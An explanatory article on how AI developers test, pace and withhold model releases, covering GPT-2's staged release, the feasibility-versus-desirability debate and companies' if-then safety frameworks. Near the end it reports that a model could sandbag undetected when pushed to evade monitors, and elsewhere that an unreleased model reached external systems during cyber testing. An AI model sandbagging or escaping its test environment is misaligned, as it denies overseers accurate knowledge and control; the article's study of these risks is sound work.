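# Whether AI developers can hold back their own releases, and whether "can it be done" or "should it be deployed" decides

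## How AI models are released and how a developer can hold one back

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model, which means making it available to people outside the company. Most have promised to hold back a model that turns out to be too dangerous.

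### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. In the research stage, the developer trains the model on a very large body of text and other data, then refines it. Much of the refining uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that gains in ability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A model may therefore never be finished on a single day, and a company that wants to stop can do so at several points.

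Testing overlaps with the release process. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI assesses four kinds of danger: large-scale cyberattacks; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass manipulation of people; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct the model or shut it down. The company runs a set of tests before deployment and may continue its assessment afterward. For manipulation, it expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand.

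Internal use is a developer's use of its own unreleased model, for example to write code or do AI research. At this stage, a model can do a lot of work and cause some damage before the public knows about it.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews two reports before the company decides whether to release a model. One covers whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's rules call for stronger safeguards or a halt. The other covers the safeguards, the measures that make a model harder to misuse, steal or lose control of. The group then advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI explained when it introduced the second report. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the leadership can approve or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the outcome.

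Checks on the earlier steps are more recent. By November 2026 OpenAI required a review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before it could be released. Everyone with a formal vote in this procedure works for the company or sits on its board. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that making this documentation as rigorous as it is in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

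### Forms of release

A developer can build a model into a product, such as a chatbot website, or offer an interface for programmers (an API) through which other firms' software sends requests to the model and gets answers back. In both cases the model stays on computers under the developer's control, so the developer can watch how people use it, add a filter, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. Withdrawal ends further use but does not undo what users have already done.

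When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and can remove its safeguards. The developer cannot reverse this kind of release because it cannot recall the copies.

Companies have long disagreed about whether to release model weights openly. According to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by 2023 Meta had opened some of its most advanced models, while most of the other leading American companies were more reluctant and sometimes cited misuse. Supporters of open weights argued that openness makes developers more accountable and lets many people look for safety problems at once. Companies on both sides also had business motives.

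A developer can also lose the choice to hold a model back if its weights leak. In 2022, Stability AI began by offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A developer can therefore reverse a hosted release only for as long as it keeps the weights secure.

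### Forms of restraint

A developer's earliest option is not to train the model. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. "Pacing" means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

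A developer can limit its own staff's use of a model. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes a case from July. OpenAI had let staff use a model on long, open-ended tasks, including mathematical work that it said led to the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. It paused access because the model had begun to fail in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) attributes the failures to the model's persistence, which gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI built new tests from the failures and partly restored access.

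A developer can delay or withhold the release of a finished model. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company said "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Short of that, a developer can restrict a release in several ways. It can choose the users. In June 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and open access customer by customer, with approval for each. A developer can also release a model in stages over a set period and look for harm between stages; GPT-2, described below, is the standard example. Or it can release the model to everyone and block some of what it can do. Bengio and colleagues recorded that several companies added safeguards to new models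 in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Outsiders can check only some of these measures. Staged release is the easiest to check because every stage is public. Anyone with an account can try to get around a blocked capability, but ordinary users cannot see how the model would perform without the block. When a company releases a model only to chosen customers, those customers know about the restriction, and reporters may find out. A delay is visible only if the company has already announced the model or a release date. Outsiders cannot see restraint in training or internal use, and the public knows of the two cases above because OpenAI chose to write about them. Outsiders also cannot tell whether an unreleased model is being held back out of caution, is unfinished, or is too expensive to run.

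### The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

The first well-known case of a developer holding back a language model was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model was very small by present standards, with 1.5 billion parameters (in effect, weights). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The company refused to publish the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, and it listed misleading news articles, online impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing as possible misuses. It released a much smaller version with a technical paper but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights.

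OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that other researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time for a discussion. The company called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure that it was right. Six months later, MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

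The phrase "staged release" arrived only in May, when OpenAI revised its position. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, set out the full sequence, which took nine months:

| Date (2019) | Largest version public | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
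| August | 774 million | A first report on the release, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | The updated report, and a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

Between stages of the release, four American research institutions studied GPT-2, some of them with access to versions that were still unreleased. OpenAI summarised what it had learned when it released the full model. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. However, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector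 caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

OpenAI went ahead partly because it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That is fairly weak evidence about the original fear, because the company had mainly watched public forums, where Solaiman and colleagues conceded that states and sophisticated criminal groups would be difficult to observe. The lack of strong evidence could also mean either that the delay prevented abuse or that there was little abuse to prevent.

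By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and several were similarly cautious. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their own model, GROVER, and Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, dropped a plan to publish a replica after talking to other researchers. But also in August, about six months after OpenAI's announcement, a team at Brown University put the weights of a full-sized copy online before OpenAI had released its own. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that two master's students with no experience of language modelling could reproduce many of the original results for about $50,000 in computing. They argued for publishing on the grounds that delay works only if a model is hard to replicate, which GPT-2 was not, and that a public copy would help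 defenders because language models were the best available means of detecting machine-written text.

By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case. In August it had described coordination between laboratories as "difficult, but possible", and both parts proved true. Most of the groups it named went along for a while, but one that disagreed was enough to make the full-sized model public. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the effect of one laboratory's decision to publish often depends on what the others decide. They added that OpenAI had mostly been unable to find out how far the others had got.

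### Promises made in advance

OpenAI worked out its GPT-2 policy as it went along, but companies have since tended to state in advance what they will do. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. Seven companies made such commitments to the White House in 2023, but Ee and O'Brien pointed out that these did not cover how safety test results would affect a decision to deploy.

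A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, OpenAI and other companies pledged to publish such frameworks, according to OpenAI, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had since done so. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists among the shared features a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the company can put the right protections in place. Bengio and colleagues found that most of these measures remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

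A company that promises to halt gives up nothing until the day the promise applies, when a rival may be about to release something similar. The first question is therefore whether anyone has reason to believe the promise. The second is what should decide a release, since whether a company can build a capability, or make it safe, is separate from whether anyone should deploy it. The third is what could replace company promises if they prove too weak to rely on.

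## Whether a capability can be achieved and whether it should be deployed

A decision to release an AI system depends on feasibility, or whether a developer can build it, and desirability, or whether they should deploy it given its benefits, its harms and who bears them, and the alternatives. A working prototype shows only that the system is feasible.

### What "feasible" and "desirable" mean

"Feasible" is narrower than "possible". It is possible that every AI company will happen to stop training on the same morning, but nobody can make that happen. Something is feasible for someone if they would have a fair chance of succeeding if they tried. Feasibility therefore comes in degrees, and it depends on which facts one treats as fixed. A company with weak security may be unable to protect a model's weights from theft this year but able to next year.

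People who argue about AI releases use the word for three different things:

- **Building the capability.** Can a developer make a model that does the task?
- **Making it safe enough.** Can the developer reduce the harm to a level that people should accept?
- **Keeping a restraint.** Can a company, or all companies together, hold the capability back for as long as they intend to?

The answers can differ for a single model. OpenAI had built GPT-2 and withheld the full version until its release schedule ended. It was less clear that the company could make the model safe to publish, and restraint across the field failed once the Brown University copy was online.

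Philosophers have long held that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, examine a version in which a person ought to do something only if it is feasible for them. The principle doesn't imply that a company should do something because it can. Something infeasible can also still be desirable, as a cure for every cancer would be even if nobody could produce one. Under the same principle, companies have no duty to hold a model back if they cannot do so, which gives anyone who wants to release it a motive to describe restraint as impossible.

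There are real systems for all four combinations of answers. The two failures in the table below come from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The chemistry program comes from *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), an essay by Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

| | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
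| **Achievable** | Dendral, a program that by 1972 contained more chemistry than many chemists with doctorates knew | GPT-2 after further training to produce extremist propaganda |
| **Not achievable** | IBM's Watson as an adviser on cancer treatment, with the patient records then available | A program to tell from a photograph whether someone is a criminal, which researchers at Harrisburg University announced in 2020 |

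The two systems in the bottom row failed for different reasons. IBM trained one cancer product partly on invented patients, and the product gave "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In another project, IBM's software could not reliably extract the timing of treatments from doctors' scattered notes. Raji and colleagues call such tasks practically impossible, and a later developer with better records and methods could move cancer advice into the top row. But they class the criminality program as conceptually impossible. Citing an open letter from critics, they say the only plausible link between a face and a criminal record is bias in whom society labels a criminal, and better data would not fix that.

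Whether a system should be deployed depends on its use as much as on the system itself. Speech recognition software can take dictation for someone who cannot type, and can also sort through tapped phone calls. A frontier model has a very large number of uses, including some that should be allowed and some that should not. That is one reason for a developer to release a model with some capabilities blocked instead of approving or rejecting it whole.

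### The step from "can" to "should"

Hasan Ozbekhan, a writer on planning, named the habit of treating the judgement that something can be done as if it settled whether it should be done. The full title of his essay *The Triumph of Technology* (1967) ends with the words "'Can' Implies 'Ought'", which reverse the philosophers' principle that "ought" implies "can". Later writers called the habit the technological imperative and gave it at least three meanings. If people can do something, then they morally ought to do it, or in practice they have to, or sooner or later they will. Only the first is a moral claim. The last is a forecast, which someone could believe and deeply regret.

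As a remedy, Ozbekhan proposed in *The Triumph of Technology* that planners first establish norms and then assess feasibility in the light of them. He expected this to free policy from "expediency" and let people understand it in terms of "relevance". For example, a hospital that began with a program for predicting sepsis would probably never consider hiring more nurses. If it began with the aim of reducing deaths from sepsis, it would compare the feasible ways of doing so, which might include the program, more nurses or faster laboratory tests.

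The order has a weakness, because people cannot set norms for things that nobody has imagined. Weizenbaum's example was the microscope, whose largest effects were indirect. It prepared the way for the germ theory of disease at a time when most people thought illness was a punishment from God, and nobody in the seventeenth century could have foreseen that change. A planner who funded only instruments that served an existing aim might have rejected the microscope. Planners therefore have to revise their aims as they learn what is feasible, though they don't have to use every new ability.

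Weizenbaum complained of a similar substitution in 1972. He wrote that technologists ask whether a thing will work when an ordinary person might ask whether it is good, and ask what would make such things safe when an ordinary person might ask "Do we need these things?" The second substitution is easier to miss in a company's release process, because a developer can spend months finding out whether its safeguards are adequate without ever asking whether the product is worth the remaining risk.

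A lecture at the University of St Andrews on Weizenbaum's later book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, repeats his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing in the Vietnam War. They did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they offered a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines.

AI developers rarely argue that they should build something simply because they can. The usual argument has more steps:

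1. The capability can be built.
2. If it can be built, someone will deploy it.
3. If someone will deploy it, it is better that we do so than that they do.
4. Therefore we should deploy it.

Both premises are empirical. A developer can often prove Premise 1 by building the system, but Premise 2 is a forecast about other people. GPT-2 gives the forecast some support, since it took only one group to publish a copy. The forecast also needs a date, because a rival who would deploy in five years leaves much more time to prepare than one who would deploy next month.

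Premise 3 mixes facts with values. The factual questions are whether "our" release would replace the rival's or add a second dangerous system, and whether ours would be safer. The value questions are what counts as "better" and how much weight people should give to their own part in a harm. Weizenbaum called "if I don't do it, someone else will" a "thoroughly immoral" position. He thought that anyone who claimed autonomy and dignity had to reject the idea that such systems were inevitable, and that individual computer scientists could and must decide for themselves.

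Someone who judges acts only by their results can reply that refusing is self-indulgent. If a rival's version is certain to arrive and certain to be worse, refusing lets the developer avoid taking part in the harm but leaves people exposed to the worse version. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on that certainty, and Premise 2 can be correct only because people believe it. If three companies would each hold back provided that the others did, but each expects the others to go ahead, all three will deploy, as each predicted.

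Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Premise 3 compares "we deploy" with "they deploy" and omits the company's other options, such as restricting its release to people who defend computer networks, or asking for a law that binds the rival too. The argument needs a further premise, that no such option is better, and people who make the argument seldom state it.

### Tasks that Weizenbaum would not give to computers

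Weizenbaum not only asked people to keep the two judgements apart but also thought they should never hand some tasks to computers, however capable the computers became. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's own words into questions. *The Limits of Computation* recounts that he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but argued that they "ought not be given such tasks". In his view, a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but always on a basis that no human being should be willing to accept.

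He based this on a distinction between deciding and choosing. According to Just Tech's short guide to the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a calculation that somebody can ultimately program, while choosing takes judgement, which draws on things outside mathematics, such as emotion.

Weizenbaum also offered two criteria, quoted by the Canadian writer Stephen Downes, for work that researchers should avoid. The first covers projects that he thought ought to disgust any civilised person, such as a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. The second covers projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", such as automatic speech recognition.

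The worry about irreversibility came from watching large computer systems. In 1972, Weizenbaum pointed to operating systems that nobody liked but that couldn't be replaced because too many people depended on them. *Eliza's world* quotes a later passage in which he wrote that introducing computers into some complex human activities "may constitute an irreversible commitment".

Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book to a short argument. Bruce Buchanan was a Stanford computer scientist who had helped to build Dendral. In his version:

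- It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
- Computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into a language.
- Therefore it is wrong to have computers perform tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

The second premise is a claim about feasibility. If Weizenbaum's whole case rested on it, a sufficiently capable machine would refute him, but he did not think that such a machine would. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), which answered a hostile review by one of the founders of AI research, Weizenbaum said that he saw no way to set a limit on a computer's intelligence. But a computer would learn about the world through a different kind of experience, so its intelligence would remain alien in some human affairs. He also objected to psychotherapy by machine regardless of the machine's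 ability, remarking that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders. He believed that such therapy would lead patients to regard themselves as objects, and that the resulting image of what it means to be human would do too much harm to human culture.

Buchanan thought the criteria covered far too much. Almost any research on energy, communication or transport that was interesting enough to be applied would have unforeseeable side effects or could be used to attack life. The rule about whole persons was also hard to apply, since people sometimes want to be anonymous, as when they vote. Weizenbaum had said that his judgements bound only himself and that others should consult their own consciences. Buchanan answered that it is no great comfort to hear that a scientist has consulted their conscience, since nobody else can see into it. If scientists do not give reasons for stopping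 or continuing research, the public and its representatives cannot make informed decisions about it.

In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) asked how a graduate student could be sure of not doing research that Weizenbaum would call obscene. He considered work on a computer psychotherapist premature, but asked whether it would be immoral if researchers took the usual medical precautions of testing for efficacy and side effects. He also disputed the claim about alien intelligence, arguing that people who are both deaf and blind develop views of the world similar to other people's, despite having very different experience.

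McCarthy's proposal would address much of what people fear from a machine therapist, because a trial can show whether patients get better or worse. But it would not settle Weizenbaum's last objection, since a trial compares treated patients with untreated ones, and a gradual change in how a whole society thinks about people would affect both groups alike. Weizenbaum gave no way to tell whether such a change was happening, so nobody could show that he was wrong.

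Buchanan suggested a more practical test, which requires a competent manager who understands the basis of a program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. A program becomes less dangerous if it can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. This test would permit an AI system to advise a judge only if the judge could examine its advice.

Speech recognition was developed despite Weizenbaum's objections. *And finally …*, from the same St Andrews lectures, lists his reasons for avoiding it, including the expense and the monitoring of phone calls, and ends with "Sorry Joe, AI is out there". We can learn a good deal about the feasibility of restraint from the fact that one scientist's refusal did not stop the field, but much less about whether he was right to object. His criterion of irreversibility is too broad as a ban, but it is still a reason to ask for stronger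 evidence before a step that nobody can take back, such as publishing a model's weights.

### Systems that people debate as if they worked

Weizenbaum also thought that the harm from computers would come more from the abilities people attributed to them than from what they could do. Fifty years later, Raji and colleagues similarly complained that critics, regulators and companies in the AI ethics debate were arguing about whether systems were fair, explainable or open to misuse without asking whether they worked. Raji and colleagues call taking it for granted that the systems work the functionality assumption.

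Audits of hiring software are one example. An auditor typically checks whether the program selects candidates from protected groups at no less than 80% of the rate for others, a rule of thumb in American employment practice. Auditors rarely ask whether the program can identify good employees, so a program that picked people at random could pass.

Raji and colleagues studied how AI systems fail, using a public collection of more than 800 incidents and controversies that journalists helped build. They kept the 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which technology described as AI or data-driven had caused the reported harm by failing. They sorted these cases into four groups by cause: impossible tasks, bad engineering, failures that appeared only in use, and sellers' exaggerated or inaccurate descriptions of what the product could do.

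Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud, and one of them had to file for bankruptcy. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to find foreign students who had sent someone else to take their English exam. It labelled 97% of the tests suspicious, and the government began cancelling visas without checking the method. New York's transport authority continued a face recognition pilot despite a reported error rate of 100%.

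These cases show that governments and companies will deploy systems that do not work, and that arguing about whether a system is desirable may not stop them. The cases cannot show how often AI fails, because Raji and colleagues selected them for having failed. Asking first whether a system works is practical because this is usually easier to measure than whether it is desirable. If it does not work, it has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

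Whether a capability works can't always be settled before asking whether to deploy it, because deciding what counts as "working" already involves a judgement about harm. The designers of the exam software could have set it to catch more cheats or to accuse fewer honest students, and they couldn't determine which error was worse on technical grounds. The required success rate also depends on the user. A program that is right one time in ten is useless for paying benefits, but it may suit a criminal who sends thousands of fraudulent messages and needs only a few replies.

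In 2022, Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of an AI system "extremely premature" because such fears presuppose a system that works. This part of their argument is now much weaker, because by August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had reached external systems during a test. For frontier models, the mistaken assumption is now sometimes the opposite one, and a critic who assumes that a dangerous capability does not work may be making the less cautious mistake.

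The rest of the argument still applies to general-purpose models. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted the list of failure types and warned that some problems may appear only in real use, so even informative tests before deployment cannot show for certain whether a product works.

### Face recognition and emotion recognition

Companies have withdrawn working products because of how people might use them. The best-known withdrawals concern face recognition software, which identifies a person by comparing a photograph with a database. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California used Amazon's product, Rekognition, to compare photographs of members of Congress with police mugshots. Raji and colleagues report that the software, on its default setting, falsely matched 28 members, a disproportionate share of them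 people of colour. Amazon replied that police should set the software to report only matches with a confidence of at least 95% or 99%. But its own marketing had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police customer said it had not known to change the setting.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies announced limits on face recognition sales within a week. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software, and objected to its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon barred police from using Rekognition's face recognition for one year, hoping to give Congress time to pass rules. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

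The three policies have since diverged. Amazon extended its bar indefinitely in 2021. In 2024 Microsoft added a ban on face recognition by American police through Azure OpenAI, its service for accessing OpenAI's models. IBM's promise was narrower than many people had supposed. The Verge reported in 2023 that the company had signed a contract with the British government for a biometrics system that would include face matching. IBM said this was consistent with its position because it had given up general-purpose products and the system was not for mass surveillance.

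Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion recognition in 2022, by contrast, was partly about whether the product worked. The company stopped offering new customers software that inferred a person's emotional state from their face, and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. It cited privacy, the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, and doubts about whether the inferences held across regions and groups of people. Raji and colleagues likewise place emotion detection among the tasks that may be conceptually impossible, and quote legal scholars who say that its makers rely on "oversimplified, questionable taxonomies".

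Different evidence could lead a company to reverse each kind of withdrawal. Better science might answer most of Microsoft's stated case against emotion recognition. Better accuracy would answer the complaint about the 28 members of Congress but strengthen IBM's objection, since a government that wants to follow everyone through a city needs software that makes few mistakes. Amazon and Microsoft were waiting for a law rather than for evidence about accuracy or harm, so they left lawmakers to judge whether the technology was desirable.

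### Putting numbers on a release

A simple way to judge whether a release is desirable is to compare its benefit with its expected harm, which is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. Medicine regulators make a similar but less mechanical comparison, while AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for danger. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a company has a model whose release would bring 10 units of benefit but carry a 2% chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, twice the benefit, so the company should not release the model. If safeguards cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected harm falls to 5, and the company should release it. The expected harm equals the benefit when the chance of disaster is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%.

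| | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Benefit minus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 2% | 20 | −10 |
| With safeguards that work | 0.5% | 5 | +5 |
| With safeguards that have a one-in-three chance of doing nothing | 1% | 10 | 0 |

The capability is the same in every row, but how safe the company can make it varies. Evidence about whether it can be made safe can therefore change the judgement about whether to deploy it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this point about AI as a whole in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and so rejects the comparison to a throw of dice with fixed odds.

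In the last row, a one-in-three doubt about the safeguards is enough to eliminate the case for release, so the decision depends heavily on a number that nobody knows well. A company can count how often its safeguards fail in tests, but it has no comparable record for a disaster that has never happened, and its staff have reasons to prefer a low estimate.

This kind of doubt can make waiting worthwhile, especially if the release is irreversible. Suppose a year of further testing would show for certain whether the safeguards work, but the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 8. If the company publishes the weights now, its expected gain is zero, as in the last row. If it waits, it has a two-in-three chance of learning that the safeguards work and releasing for a net gain of 8 − 5 = 3. If they do not work, it does not release and gains nothing. Waiting therefore has an expected value of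 2, compared with zero for publishing now. The case for waiting is weaker with a hosted model, which the company can withdraw if early signs are bad.

The sum also doesn't show how the benefits and harms are distributed. The 10 units may go to the company and its customers while the 1,000 fall on people who have never used the product. The total would be the same if the same people took both the risk and the reward. It also doesn't show whether anyone agreed to the risk. A patient who joins a drug trial has accepted some danger after hearing about it, but nobody asks the people living near a water plant before releasing a model that could help someone attack it. Some philosophers would answer that a large enough benefit justifies imposing a small risk on strangers, as drivers do. Others hold that people may refuse to be exposed to a catastrophe for somebody else's profit, whatever the total.

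Finally, the calculation assumes that holding back leads to no harm. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model the next day, the company's restraint might avoid very little of the 20 units. The calculation should compare the world with the release to the world without it, which depends on what rivals would do.

### Amodei's two claims about a pause

In the same essay, from November 2026, Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether a pause could be maintained depends on whether governments could detect large training runs, whether the United States and China would accept an agreement, and how quickly somebody who broke it could get ahead. Whether a pause is desirable depends on how much harm it would do, for instance by delaying medical treatments, and how much danger the extra time would remove.

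Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. None of them explains why governments could not enforce a joint pause. The first assumes that authoritarian states would keep building AI, which is part of what anyone claiming that a joint pause is infeasible needs to show. If those states stopped too, the first reason would be much weaker. The claim that one-sided restraint is undesirable therefore depends largely on the claim that joint restraint is infeasible.

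The other two reasons would count against a pause even if everyone kept to it. Delaying great benefits is a loss, above all to people who would die before the benefits arrived. The belief that AI can be built safely is about whether safety is feasible, and Amodei says that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". So he thinks one company can stop, and what he considers infeasible must be getting the rest of the world to stop.

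Amodei wants AI development to slow down. He proposes that democratic governments and industry govern its pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety. This plan shares many requirements with an enforced pause, such as knowing who is training what and being able to halt a dangerous run. Someone who thinks pacing is feasible and a pause is not therefore has to explain why. Governments might, for example, accept a slower race more readily than no race, but that claim about how governments behave needs its own evidence.

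## What the companies' own release tests ask

The companies' safety frameworks break a release decision into steps, most of which are about feasibility: whether a model can do something dangerous, and whether the company can make it safe enough. Whether anyone should have the capability at all comes up mainly when a company chooses its customers.

### If-then commitments

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind resemble if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. A developer or regulator states that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place. If the protections are not ready, the developer delays deployment, and if necessary development, until they are.

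Karnofsky works through one example. The capability, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Once a model can do this, two rules apply:

- The developer may deploy it only in ways that would make a determined person reliably fail to get such advice.
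- The developer may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

A developer that cannot follow both rules should not deploy or even store the model. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs, because it would already be storing any finished model that crossed the tripwire.

The design appeals both to people who expect the capability soon, because they get real protections, and to people who think it will never arrive, because they expect the promise to require little beyond running the tests. Karnofsky says that whether any such commitment is wise depends on the details of the risk, and he provisionally assumes a version whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. That is a large assumption about the rule, and it leaves open whether the model itself would be worth having.

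OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has the same design with more stages:

| Step | What happens | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Staff run automated tests and sometimes longer studies | Can the model do it? |
| Compare with the threshold | The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed it | Can the model do it? |
| Apply safeguards | Staff add protections and measure how well they work | Can the company make it safe? |
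| Judge the remaining risk | The group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient | Is it safe enough? |
| Decide | The leadership accepts or rejects the group's advice | Should the company go ahead? |

### Testing for a dangerous capability

The most direct test of Karnofsky's tripwire would be to give people with no expertise a laboratory and the model, and see whether they could make a weapon. Nobody can responsibly do that, so he lists substitutes. Participants can attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen. A human expert can stand in for a future model and answer participants' questions, which shows where advice helps most. The cheapest substitute, and the most common in 2024, is to ask the model questions about chemistry or biology.

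The cheap tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably cannot help make a weapon. But a model that passes may still lack a skill the real task needs. The tests therefore work well for clearing weak models but become less informative as models improve. Anthropic (2026) ran into this problem in February, when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 against a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out this level of ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that it would not rely on that judgement alone.

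Tests can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to use the model. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's rules, the company can either find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's real ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors.

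### Where the thresholds lie

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. To be tracked, a capability must be able to cause "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be measurable, make something possible that the tools of 2021 did not, and threaten harm that is immediate or beyond remedy. In 2025 OpenAI dropped mass persuasion from the list because it did not fit these criteria, and now addresses it through rules on how customers may use its products. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers other dangers too and was written to comply with laws in California and the European Union.

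Each tracked capability has two levels. "High" means that the model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and "Critical" that it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. For cyberattacks the levels are:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Secure the model during development, and add safeguards before release or large-scale internal use |
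| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

A test score alone does not determine which level applies. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores in advance, but the advisory group makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence and can order more research first.

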